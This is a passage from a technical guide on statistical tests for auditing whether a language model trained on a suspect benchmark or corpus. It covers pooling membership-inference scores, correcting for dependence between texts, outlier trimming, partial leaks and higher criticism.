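| 0.51 | 0.035 | 9,840 | Min-K% and similar scores on Pythia, at best |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | 2,460 | Loss alone on OLMo 2 1B (Banaei and colleagues) |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 390 | 128 reference models, in the weakest case |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 96 | Earlier checkpoint as reference (Banaei and colleagues) |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 28 | Ratio to compressed length, OLMo 2 average |

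Halving the shift quadruples the number of texts needed, so a slightly better score can help more than a much larger benchmark. A stricter significance threshold also increases the number needed. For an AUC of 0.55, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 390 texts in each group to about 980.

If the reference set is as large as the benchmark, the lowest AUC that an auditor could detect with 80% power is about 0.58 for the programming benchmark HumanEval (164 problems), 0.53 for the test split of GSM8K (1,319 questions) and 0.51 for that of MMLU (about 14,000 questions). For the running example of 1,000 questions, the limit is 0.531. Even unlimited reference texts would lower it only to 0.522, because the suspect set stays the same size. An auditor with this benchmark and a score as weak as the loss in Banaei and colleagues' experiment would therefore probably miss a full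 leak.

Puerto and colleagues suggest that pooling is worthwhile once the AUC for single paragraphs exceeds about 0.51. In their experiments, paragraph AUCs of 0.51 gave collection AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, and paragraph AUCs of 0.53 gave between 0.6 and 0.9. The formula has no such cutoff, but the number of texts needed rises so steeply as the AUC approaches 0.5 that the practical advice is similar.

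With matched pairs, the auditor can use the difference within each pair and drop the factor of 2. The shift d is then the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Banaei and colleagues found d to be 0.71 with a near-perfect reference model and 0.27 with the earlier checkpoint. The formula gives 13 and 85 pairs, close to their estimates of 13 and 87.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, so converting from AUC can be too optimistic. Their AUC of 0.767 would imply a shift of 1.03 standard deviations, which requires 12 texts in each group. But scores for held-out documents had a standard deviation of 0.0286 nats per token, so the average effect of 0.0221 was a shift of only about 0.77, which requires about 21 texts. The smaller shift also predicts AUCs of 0.958 for groups of ten and 0.993 for groups of twenty, close to the measured 0.949 and 0.990.

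A rank test can do better when some scores are widely scattered. The Mann–Whitney test puts all the scores in order and checks whether the suspect texts tend to rank higher than the reference texts. It depends on the AUC rather than the standard deviation, so it would need only about 15 texts in each group here. When scores are normally distributed, it needs about 5% more texts than the t-test, a small increase that is worth accepting for the protection against scattered scores. Puerto and colleagues obtained higher AUCs with the rank test on eight of ten types of data, although the differences were mostly small compared with the variation between runs.

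### Weighting texts and combining scores

Some texts should count more than others. For Stouffer's rule, the likelihood ratio implies weighting each z-score in proportion to its expected shift. The formula in the table follows Cousins. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy give the variance of the weighted sum as Σwᵢ, apparently a misprint for Σwᵢ².

Weighting each text by the square root of its length, as statisticians often weight results by the square root of sample size, would give too much weight to long papers. On arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues' AUC rose from 0.587 when they scored only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 at 4,096, but scoring the rest of each paper added almost nothing. Token-level noise made up only about 9% of the variance, and scoring more tokens could not reduce the differences between papers. An auditor of a similar corpus could stop increasing the weight at about 4,000 tokens.

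If the auditor also has several scores for each text, adding them with equal weights is risky. When Banaei and colleagues combined their reference ratio with Min-K%, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.816, but combining it with a close variant, Min-K%++, lowered the AUC to 0.665.

Learned weights, like those in LLM dataset inference, can reduce this risk. Niu and colleagues fit theirs by logistic instead of linear regression, so each text's score estimates the log odds that the text is a member. Apart from a constant, these scores approximate the log likelihood ratio, so summing them over texts approximates the best possible test.

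The gain from pooling depends on how correlated the scores are. For example, if two scores each shift by 0.2 standard deviations, either one alone would require about 310 texts in each group. Combining them cuts this to about 155 if they are independent, but only to about 295 if their correlation is 0.9. Adding dozens of variants of the loss therefore contributes much less evidence than adding as many independent scores would.

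Niu and colleagues did find gains on fine-tuned models. For synthetic educational texts, their combined score reached an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.807 for the best of four existing scores. For medical questions and answers, the figures were 0.970 and 0.935. The best existing score differed between the two datasets, so an auditor who chose a single score based on one dataset could have chosen badly for the other.

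The weights must be fitted on texts that are not used in the test. Suppose an auditor fits 52 scores of pure noise to 500 suspect and 500 reference texts, then tests the combined score on those same texts. On average, the regression explains about 5% of the variation in the labels by chance, which gives a t-statistic of about 7.4 and a p-value below one in a trillion, even if the model trained on none of the texts. On new texts, the same weights would give an average t-statistic of zero.

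One way to get separate data for fitting the weights is to split both sets in half, as in LLM dataset inference. For the 1,000-question benchmark, this raises the lowest detectable AUC from 0.531 to 0.544, so the learned weights have to improve the score's AUC by at least that much to be worthwhile. Puerto and colleagues instead fitted their weights on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. This leaves the whole suspect set for the test, but an outside auditor may not have any known members without the developer's help. Niu and colleagues suggest asking the developer for a small labeled set. Using weights fitted on another type of text would keep the test valid if the comparison is otherwise fair, but could greatly reduce its power.

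### What happens when the auditor removes outliers

A few extreme scores can hide a real difference, and this loss of power is a more common problem than a false positive. If one score in the suspect set grows without limit, it raises the average and the standard error together, and t approaches 1 however strong the evidence was before. An outlier therefore seldom creates a false positive on its own, as *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests* explains.

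Maini and colleagues replace the top and bottom 2.5% of each score's values with that score's average before fitting the weights, then remove the top and bottom 2.5% of the combined scores before the t-test. They tried several treatments and rejected some that made the procedure less reliable. This choice may partly explain why their final results have no false positives.

Removing outliers can also make an ordinary t-test invalid. The remaining scores vary less than the originals, so the usual formula understates the standard error. If both sets have normal scores and the auditor drops 2.5% from each end of each set, t is about 12% too large. A nominal false positive rate of 5% then becomes about 7%, and a nominal 0.1% becomes about 0.3%. A permutation test can avoid the problem. The auditor shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference" many times, repeats the removal and the calculation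 after each shuffle, and finds how often a shuffled result is at least as large as the real one. This works if the texts in the two sets would be interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

Trimming can also discard the evidence. If ten of the 1,000 benchmark questions leaked and have the ten highest scores, trimming the top 2.5% removes all ten scores. An auditor looking for a small leak should keep the extreme scores and use a rule that can handle them. Trimming does little harm when the auditor is looking for a weak shift across the whole set.

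The choice of outlier rule is as open to abuse as the choice of pooling rule. In simulations of psychology experiments, *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* found that picking the best result from three outlier methods doubled the false positive rate, and picking from six tripled it. *Big little lies* applied twelve methods in turn, testing several versions of the data each time, and the rate rose to almost 30%. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several methods also raises power. An auditor can gain that power without the extra false positives by naming the methods in advance and repeating the whole search within each shuffle of a permutation test.

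## Allowing for dependence between examples

The pooling rules in the previous section assume that each text adds separate evidence. If something moves the scores of many texts together, an auditor who treats those texts as independent will overstate the evidence. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, point out that a test that assumes independence tests both the null hypothesis and the independence assumption. An auditor who gets a small p-value from such a test cannot tell which of the two was false.

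The scores in an audit can depend on one another for several reasons:

- Passages from one document share its author, subject and formatting.
- Items from one template differ only in details. A benchmark may contain 20 arithmetic problems with the same wording but different names and numbers.
- Near-duplicates repeat the same evidence, as when a hazardous corpus includes both the preprint and the journal version of a protocol.
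- Several scores on one text often measure almost the same thing. Some of the 52 scores in LLM dataset inference differ only in whether they use perplexity or log-likelihood.
- Random splits of one suspect set reuse many of the same texts.
- A single training run produced the model behind every score, so an accident of that run can affect all of them.

### The effective sample size

The variance of a sum of n scores is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. If the scores have equal variance and the average correlation between pairs is r, the variance of their average is therefore 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. Dividing by this inflation factor gives the effective sample size:

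n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For example, 1,000 items with r = 0.01 have an inflation factor of 10.99, so they are equivalent to about 91 independent items. Adding more items can never raise that number above 1/r, which is 100. Correcting for the correlation reduces a z-score of 3.0 to 3.0/√10.99, or about 0.9, and raises the p-value from 0.001 to 0.18. An auditor who ignored the correlation and used a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 31% of models that never trained on the items.

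Even a correlation of 0.01 between items can matter. It arises whenever all the items share a random shift whose standard deviation is a tenth of that of a single score, and averaging over the items does not remove this shift. The correlation can also be concentrated in small groups. If 1,000 questions come from 50 templates of 20 questions each, with a correlation of 0.3 within templates and none between them, the average correlation over all pairs is only 0.006, but the average score is only as precise as one from about 149 independent questions.

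Geneticists have studied this problem because the activity of genes in the same biological pathway tends to rise and fall together. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated sets of 100 genes with a correlation of 0.05 and no real effect. Four existing tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% flagged between 37% and 42% of the sets, close to the 42% that the inflation factor predicts. Their own test, which estimates the factor and corrects for it, flagged just under 5%. In *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, 1,538 gene transcripts with an average correlation of 0.185 carried only as much information as 5.4 independent ones.

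The same problem arises when counting successes instead of averaging scores. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* derives the same inflation factor for the number of significant genes in a set, where r is now the correlation between the yes-or-no results.

Estimating r is harder for an auditor than for a geneticist. Wu and Smyth measure how genes vary together across repeated tissue samples. To do the same, an auditor would need several models that did not train on the suspect set, but an outside auditor usually has only the model under test. With one model, the auditor can still estimate the correlation within documents or templates by comparing the spread between groups with the spread inside them. But a shift that affects every suspect text looks exactly like a higher average, so the auditor cannot detect it with only one model.

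Even with 25 comparable models, the estimated inflation factor would have a standard error of about 29% of its value, by Wu and Smyth's approximation. The alternative is to assume a value for the correlation. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, a manual for software that includes their test, suggests 0.01 as a compromise between strict error control and rankings that biologists find easier to interpret. That compromise may suit a search for interesting genes, but an auditor about to accuse a developer needs strict error control.

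### Testing by document or template

When the dependence comes from known groups, the simplest remedy is to average the scores within each document or template and treat each average as one observation. In the example of 50 templates, the t-test then compares 50 averages, and its standard error is correct however strongly the scores within a template are correlated. Averaging loses no information here, since the 50 averages are together equivalent to the same 149 independent questions.

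The main drawback is the work of finding the groups. An auditor who misses near-duplicates in different documents will still overstate the evidence, so it is safer to make groups too large than too small. Having very few groups also raises the threshold for significance. With five templates on each side, the t-statistic must reach 1.86 for one-sided significance at 0.05, compared with about 1.65 in a large sample.

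Block permutation allows for dependence in tests that shuffle the labels "suspect" and "reference". *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes two ways to shuffle. If all the passages in a document have the same label, the auditor should move whole documents between the sets. If each template has both suspect and reference items, the auditor should shuffle only within templates. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks controls false positives even when observations are strongly dependent, but loses some power because fewer arrangements are possible. For example, with four suspect and four reference documents, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.014. With six of each, there are 924 ways and the minimum is about 0.001.

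In the blog experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the false detection arose partly because the test treated passages from the same post as independent. The researchers had divided the posts at random, so shuffling labels over whole posts would have given a valid test.

### Correcting for known correlations

Sometimes the p-values don't fall into separate groups, but the auditor knows how strongly they are related. Suppose an auditor compares five suspect sets with one shared reference set and wants to pool the five p-values. If the reference set happens to have unusually low scores, all five comparisons will look like evidence of training. If all six sets have the same size and variance, the correlation between any two comparisons is 0.5, since half the noise in each difference comes from the shared set. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics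 Data* faced the same problem, because the studies it pooled used the same normal tissue as controls.

Brown's method adjusts Fisher's rule for such correlations. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out the calculation. For k p-values, Fisher's statistic X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ has an average of 2k under the null hypothesis whether or not they are independent, but its variance becomes

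Var(X) = 4k + 2 Σ Cov(−2 ln pᵢ, −2 ln pⱼ), summed over all pairs.

Brown then replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with a stretched one with this average and variance. The auditor divides X by c = Var(X)/(4k) and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with 8k²/Var(X) degrees of freedom.

The previous section pooled five p-values of 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, for which X is 18.06. Suppose they come from the five comparisons above. When two z-scores have a positive correlation ρ, the covariance of their terms in X is approximately ρ(3.25 + 0.75ρ), or 1.81 for ρ = 0.5. With ten pairs, the variance of X rises from 20 to about 56. The auditor divides 18.06 by 2.81 to get 6.42 and uses 3.56 degrees of freedom. The pooled p-value is about 0.13, compared with 0.054 under independence. Stouffer's rule needs only a larger divisor, √15 instead of √5, and its p-value rises from 0.025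 to 0.13.

Brown's method assumes that each pair of z-scores follows a bivariate normal distribution, and its results are only as accurate as the correlations the auditor supplies. It works best for combining several scores on the same texts, because the auditor can then measure how the scores correlate across texts with just one model.

### Rules that need no correlations

The Cauchy combination test is designed for p-values whose correlations the auditor doesn't know. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, convert each p-value into tan((0.5 − p)π), take the average T, and calculate

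pooled p-value = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

Under the null hypothesis, each converted value follows the standard Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that averaging does not narrow it. The average of independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, and so does the average of identical copies. The formula is therefore exact when the p-values are independent and also when they are all equal.

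Between these extremes it is an approximation. Liu and Xie prove that it becomes accurate for very small p-values if each pair of z-scores is bivariate normal. With many p-values, their proof also requires limits on the correlations, which are not met if all the scores share a common correlation. Long, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* that weaker conditions are enough, although the title suggests that none are needed. In their simulations, the approximation held for p-values of 0.05 and below, even with 500 tests whose pairwise correlations were all 0.8.

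For the five p-values, the converted values are 7.92, 3.08, 1.38, 0.73 and 0. Their average is 2.62, which gives a pooled p-value of about 0.12. The smallest p-value supplies 60% of the total, so the Cauchy test is better at finding a few strongly memorized texts than a weak shift across a whole benchmark. Like Stouffer's rule, it lets high p-values cancel low ones and fails if any p-value is exactly 1.

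Other rules are valid under any dependence. Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, review an old result that twice the average p-value is always a valid p-value. The plain average is not always valid, as an example with two p-values shows. Let the first, P, be uniform between 0 and 1. Let the second be 0.10 − P when P is 0.10 or less, and P otherwise. The second is also uniform, so each is valid on its own. But their average is at most 0.05 in 10% of cases, twice as often as a valid p-value can be. For the five p-values, twice the average is 0.46.

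The harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of 1/pᵢ, gives more weight to small p-values. In the example it is 0.11, close to the Cauchy result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, prove that the two methods give nearly the same result when at least one p-value is very small and none is close to 1. They also show that the raw harmonic mean falls below a threshold slightly too often even when the p-values are independent, so it always needs a correction.

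To make the harmonic mean valid under any dependence, the auditor has to multiply it by a number that grows with n. Vovk and Wang's formula gives 3.56 for five p-values and 7.46 for 100. Their table lists 2.21 and 1.62, which have to be multiplied by the natural logarithm of n to get these numbers. An auditor who skipped this multiplication would report 0.24 for the five p-values instead of 0.39.

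| Rule | Result for the five p-values | Dependence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.025 | None |
| Fisher | 0.054 | None |
| Cauchy | 0.12 | Most common kinds, if the result is small |
| Brown, with correlations of 0.5 | 0.13 | Known correlations between normal z-scores |
| Bonferroni | 0.20 | Any |
| Corrected harmonic mean | 0.39 | Any |
| Twice the average | 0.46 | Any |

Bonferroni gives the smallest combined p-value here among the rules that allow any dependence, because one of the five p-values is much smaller than the rest. If all five were 0.02, Bonferroni would give 0.10 and twice the average would give 0.04.

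A guarantee under any dependence can make a test much less sensitive. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for 100 p-values and a false positive rate of 1%, the Cauchy test would need a threshold about 7.5 times as strict. Doubling the average p-value is even less suitable for pooling individual texts. If a leak raises every z-score by 0.1, the average p-value is about 0.47, and doubling it gives 0.94 however many texts the auditor has. An auditor who suspects a weak signal spread over a whole benchmark should first pool the texts by document or template. The rules that allow any dependence are better kept for merging a few p-values that each come from a large pooled test.

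### Merging overlapping splits

LLM dataset inference produces p-values of that kind. Each one depends partly on the luck of the random split between fitting and testing. *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) calls this a "p-value lottery". To reduce the luck, Maini and colleagues ran the procedure on ten random splits. Because the splits had texts in common, the p-values were dependent, and they merged them with the formula

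p_combined = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀).

This resembles the exact version of the Bonferroni correction, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, except that the correction uses the smallest p-value in every factor. The difference makes the formula far more cautious, as two lines of reasoning show:

1. Every factor is between 0 and 1, so the product is at most 1 minus the largest p-value, and p_combined is at least as large as the largest p-value.
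2. For p_combined to be α or less, p₁ must therefore be α or less, which happens with probability at most α if p₁ is valid.

The formula is thus safe under any dependence between the splits. But its result is never smaller than the largest p-value, and Vovk and colleagues call merging by the largest p-value "obviously useless". For the five p-values in the example, the largest is 0.50 and the formula gives 0.76.

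Adding splits makes the formula even more conservative. If every split gives a p-value of 0.01, the merged result is 0.096 for ten splits and 0.39 for fifty, while twice the average p-value stays at 0.02. The method still worked on the Pile because many of its p-values there were very small. With a weaker signal, the formula could easily make a real detection look insignificant.

It also makes the method's lack of false positives less informative. The formula gives 0.1 or less only if the ten p-values average at most 0.0105. Twice the average of valid p-values is also a valid p-value, so if the ten are valid, this happens at most 2.1% of the time. The 20 comparisons of unseen texts should therefore have produced at most 0.42 false positives on average, instead of the two that the threshold of 0.1 suggests.

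A faulty test could also have passed this check. Suppose correlated passages made the true variance twice what the t-test assumed, and the ten splits always agreed. The merged test would then wrongly flag about 5% of comparisons, but it would still have a 35% chance of producing no false positives in 20 independent comparisons.

An auditor can get the same protection with a smaller combined p-value. Twice the average p-value is valid for any set of splits, and *P-values for high-dimensional regression* uses twice the median. *Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) improves on both by using the exchangeability of repeated random splits. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that the factor of 2 cannot be lowered even for exchangeable p-values. Gasparin and colleagues instead calculate twice the average of the first p-value, the first two, the first three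 and so on, and report the smallest result.

If the five example p-values had come from five splits in the order listed, this rule would give 0.08, from the first split alone. In the reverse order, it would give 0.46. The auditor must use the order in which the splits were run, because sorting the p-values first would make the test invalid.

Subsampling could recover more power. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) repeats the analysis on smaller samples of the data to estimate how the averaged test statistic behaves. Its guarantees hold only in large samples, but the extra computation should be modest for an audit because the auditor can reuse the membership scores. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) explains that averaging e-values over the splits also gives a valid result.

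None of these rules accounts for dependence between the texts within a split. If the t-test treats 20 passages from one paper as independent, every split's p-value is too small, and merging the p-values cannot fix that.

### One training run behind every score

The dependence that comes from sharing a training run needs a different solution. Suppose the random seed happened to make a model unusually good at chemistry. The scores for a suspect set of chemistry protocols would all be high, and an auditor with only one model could not tell how much of this was due to the seed.

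The auditor doesn't need to know how the scores depend on one another if they treat the finished model as fixed and the texts as random, as Niu and colleagues do. Once the model is fixed, each text has a fixed score, so the scores of independently drawn texts are independent. Randomness in training can still raise or lower many scores, but if the suspect and reference texts come from the same distribution, it affects both sets equally on average and cancels out of the comparison. The effect may not cancel if the texts come from different distributions.

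Planted randomness removes even that condition. In the coin-toss design for paired questions, the tosses are the only source of randomness once the model is fixed, and they are independent even if the questions are not. The p-value of 0.006 for 540 wins in 1,000 pairs therefore needs no correction, even if all the questions came from 50 templates.

### Why these rules cannot correct a biased comparison

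Every rule in this section requires each p-value to be valid on its own, meaning it is at or below α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true. *Directional integration and pathway enrichment analysis for multi-omics data* notes that methods like Brown's adjust for correlation but still assume well-calibrated p-values. A distribution shift violates this requirement by making all the p-values too small.

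For example, suppose unseen suspect texts score 0.05 standard deviations higher than the reference texts, and ten splits give nearly identical results. With 1,000 texts on each side of each test, an auditor who flags a model when twice the average p-value is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag about 20% of clean models. With 10,000 texts on each side, that rule will wrongly flag about 94%, and the much more cautious dataset-inference formula will wrongly flag about 83%.

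An auditor who cannot remove the shift may be able to allow for its likely size. Repeating the earlier check on many pairs of unseen batches would show how much their average scores usually differ. If these shifts had a standard deviation of 0.05, including them would more than double the variance of a comparison with 1,000 texts on each side. The auditor could then detect only effects larger than about 0.08 standard deviations, however many texts were available. Plain loss on OLMo 2 1B, with its shift of about 0.07, would fall below that limit.

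## When only part of the set was used: dilution and sparse signals

A developer may have trained on only part of the suspect set. A web crawl may have picked up only some of the benchmark's questions, or a filter may have removed most of the hazardous corpus but missed a few files. The unused texts dilute the signal from the used ones, so a test based on the average score quickly loses power.

### The cost of a smaller share

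Suppose we standardize the scores so that non-members have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that members have an average of d. If the developer used a share s of the n texts, the average over all n should be about s·d. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of that average is about 1/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the pooled z-score:

z ≈ s·d·√n.

The formula treats the reference average as known exactly. If it were estimated from a reference set the same size as the suspect set, z would be smaller by a factor of √2.

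If the share of the set used in training is ten times smaller, z is also ten times smaller. Because z grows with the square root of n, the auditor then needs a hundred times as many texts to reach the same z. This example uses d = 0.3 and a one-sided threshold of 0.05.

| Share used | z with 1,000 texts | Power with 1,000 texts | Texts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5 | Over 99% | 69 |
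| 50% | 4.7 | Over 99% | 275 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 77% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 24% | 6,900 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 6% | 690,000 |

An auditor can't get 6,900 questions from a benchmark that has 1,000, so a better score is often the only remedy. Small sample sizes from experiments where the whole set was used can also mislead. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs when every document in the suspect half had been in training. If only a tenth had been, the formula implies they would need about 1,230 pairs with their near-perfect reference model and about 8,500 with the public checkpoint.

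### Partial use, padding and rare texts

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, use the term "selection" for leaks of only part of a test set. This can happen when only some of the test set's sources are in the training data, when the training data contains an older version of the test set, or when a developer's cleaning removes only some of the copies. They use "distribution" for test items scattered among unrelated documents. Scattering removes the signal that the order test of Oren and colleagues relies on, but it should have little effect on the scores of separate texts. It may also do little to prevent inflated benchmark results. When Palavalli and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on summarization test sets, scattering the items among web text usually raised later results by about as much as keeping them together.

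If the auditor can guess where a partial leak came from, testing the parts separately may recover much of the lost power. Suppose the benchmark has ten sources of 100 questions each, and one source leaked completely. With d = 0.3, pooling all 1,000 questions gives a power of 24%. Testing each source separately gives an expected z of about 3 for the leaked source, and the power to detect it is about 66% even after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests.

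Auditors weaken the signal when they pad the set with texts that the developer was never likely to have. If m texts were in the training data and the auditor adds k that were not, z is d·m/√(m + k). Adding 9,000 irrelevant papers to 1,000 hazardous protocols that were all in the training data would lower z from 9.5 to 3.0. The auditor can safely remove irrelevant texts before seeing any scores, but removing texts because their scores are low would produce false positives.

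The problem is different when a text appeared only once or twice in a vast corpus, because d falls instead of s. To measure this effect, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained the models that Wei and colleagues used in their work on spiking. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The team inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, choosing at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows the AUC for single MMLU questions in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ is a version of Min-K% that adjusts each token's probability for the model's predictions at that position.

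| Copies | 1B, loss | 8B, loss | 8B, Min-K%++ | 8B without the insertions, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.510 |
| 4 | 0.524 | 0.628 | 0.731 | 0.505 |
| 16 | 0.575 | 0.857 | 0.943 | 0.514 |
| 64 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.497 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.450 |

An AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a shift of about 0.29 standard deviations, so the d of 0.3 in the worked examples is realistic for an 8-billion-parameter model that saw each question once. The model in the last column never saw the questions, so any departure from 0.5 there is chance. For passages from little-known books, the loss had an AUC of 0.539 after one copy, but the untrained model had 0.522 on the same passages, so much of the apparent signal came from the particular passages drawn.

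Corpus size mattered too. The inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. With the number of copies held constant, Wei and colleagues found less memorization after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion on nearly every task. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, which should weaken the signal further, but they are also much larger, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the small ones. An auditor therefore can't infer d for a frontier model from the Hubble results.

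Timing also affects d. When the Hubble team inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorization of them. But in the late training stage that Banaei and colleagues studied, documents seen early in the stage ended up with about as strong an effect as those seen late. The higher learning rate early in the stage made their initial effect larger, which happened to offset the forgetting. A value of d measured on texts from one stage of training may therefore not hold for another.

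### A few strong signals among many texts

A test of the average can't distinguish a faint signal in many texts from a strong signal in a few. Banaei and colleagues measured an effect that grew in proportion to the number of copies, so ten papers seen 32 times each would raise a collection's average about as much as 300 papers seen once. But the ten would be far easier to find than the 300 with a test for extreme scores.

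In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 texts were strongly memorized, and each of those ten had an expected z-score of 4. Stouffer's z is then only 40/√1,000, or about 1.3. The smallest-p rule, which flags the model if any z-score exceeds 3.89, would miss all ten in only about one in 2,500 audits.

Neither rule works well when the signals are too rare to move the average and too weak to stand out one by one. Higher criticism is designed for this case. Its name comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprisingly high. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed the idea in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* in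 2004. Instead of counting only the results below 0.05, they try every possible cutoff and keep the most surprising count:

HC = the largest value of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n p-values and i usually runs up to n/2. The fraction i/n is the observed share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share that chance should produce. The denominator turns the difference into a z-score.

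The smallest p-values can make this statistic erratic. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, often recommend skipping any p₍ᵢ₎ at or below 1/n. In their simulations with 1,000 tests, this version had to exceed 3.17 for significance at the 5% level and 5.03 at the 0.1% level, compared with 4.77 and 30.27 for the original version.

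For example, suppose that 12 of 1,000 questions have p-values of 0.003 or lower, when chance should produce three. If the twelfth smallest is 0.003, higher criticism is at least

√1,000 × (0.012 − 0.003) / √(0.003 × 0.997) ≈ 5.2,

which is significant even at 0.1%. If the smallest p-value is 0.0002, Bonferroni gives only 0.20. The 12 questions would add about 1.1 to Stouffer's z, so the average would not reveal them either.

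### Detecting a leak without finding the texts

There is a limit to how rare and weak signals can be before no test can detect them. The mathematician Yuri Ingster found it in the 1990s, and Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, give the formula. Write the share used as s = n^(−β) and the shift as d = √(2r ln n), so that a larger β means rarer signals and a larger r means stronger ones. The detection boundary is

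r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Above this boundary, the best test's error rate approaches zero as n grows, while below it no test can reliably detect the signals. Higher criticism also works everywhere above the boundary, and the auditor can use it without knowing β or r. The lower limit, β = 1/2, means about √n leaked texts, the figure given earlier. When more texts than that have leaked, a test of the average works well.

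Identifying the texts that leaked is harder than detecting that some did. Klaus and Strimmer give the z-score at which a text is equally likely to carry a signal or not:

z = d/2 + ln((1 − s)/s)/d.

When members are rare, a high score is more likely to come from a non-member, so this cutoff rises. A typical member has a z-score of d and reaches the cutoff only if d is at least √(2 ln((1 − s)/s)). This example applies both formulas to 1,000 questions.

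| Leaked questions | Shift at the detection boundary | Shift at which a typical member reaches the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.96 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 3.72 | 3.72 |

Between the two shifts, an auditor could in theory show that some questions leaked but not say which ones. But the boundary is exact only for very large sets, and it is too low here. With ten leaked questions, the smallest-p rule needs a shift of about 2.8 for 80% power. Higher criticism may need somewhat less, but still far more than 1.52. For a benchmark of this size, the gap between the shift needed to detect a leak and the shift needed to identify the leaked questions is therefore fairly narrow.

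The gap is much wider in large collections. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, about 1,000 of them shifted by two standard deviations, and higher criticism clearly separated these simulations from ones with no signal. But only about seven of the 1,000 true signals would exceed the single-score cutoff of 4.45, along with about four of the other scores. Banaei and colleagues found a similar gap with real membership scores. They could easily detect a collection, but they could identify almost none of its members when members made up 5% or less of the candidates.

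### Why higher criticism is risky in an audit

Higher criticism has been used in genetics, astronomy and disease surveillance, but no published training-set audit appears to use it. An auditor who tried it would have to deal with correlated scores and inaccurate small p-values.

Correlated scores produce clusters of small p-values, which count as evidence in higher criticism. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 50 templates and, in the extreme case, all 20 questions from a template share one p-value. A single template with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01 is enough to exceed the threshold of 3.17. At least one template will have such a p-value in 36% of audits of models that never saw the benchmark. Donoho and Jin describe a version that transforms the scores to make use of the correlations, but it requires accurate estimates of the correlations, which an auditor with one model can rarely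 get. Pooling by template first is safer, although it leaves only 50 p-values.

The p-values must also be accurate far into the tail. If scores are normally distributed, 1.35 in 1,000 non-members should exceed a z-score of 3. If they follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, 5.9 in 1,000 will. An auditor who assumed a normal distribution would get a higher-criticism value of about 3.9 from these counts and would probably accuse an innocent developer. The error can be much larger with real scores. When Banaei and colleagues divided each document's score by its estimated noise, a cutoff that should have flagged 1% of non-members under a standard normal distribution flagged 48%.

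Ranking each text against at least 999 non-members would give p-values as low as 0.001 without assuming a distribution. Randomly shuffling the data is another option where possible. In a study of gene activity in leukemia patients, Donoho and Jin got a p-value of about 0.00005 from simulated normal scores but about 0.01 from shuffling.

The same study first subtracted the average of all the scores and divided by their standard deviation. In an audit, this would remove any difference that affects all the suspect texts equally, such as date or style. But if the whole benchmark leaked, it would also remove most of the leak's signal. Recentering therefore only makes sense in a search for a small leak, and it does not reduce heavy tails.

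### Estimating the share used

Instead of asking only whether the developer used any of the suspect set, an auditor can try to estimate how much. The suspect scores are a mixture:

distribution of suspect scores = (1 − s) × distribution for non-members + s × distribution for members.

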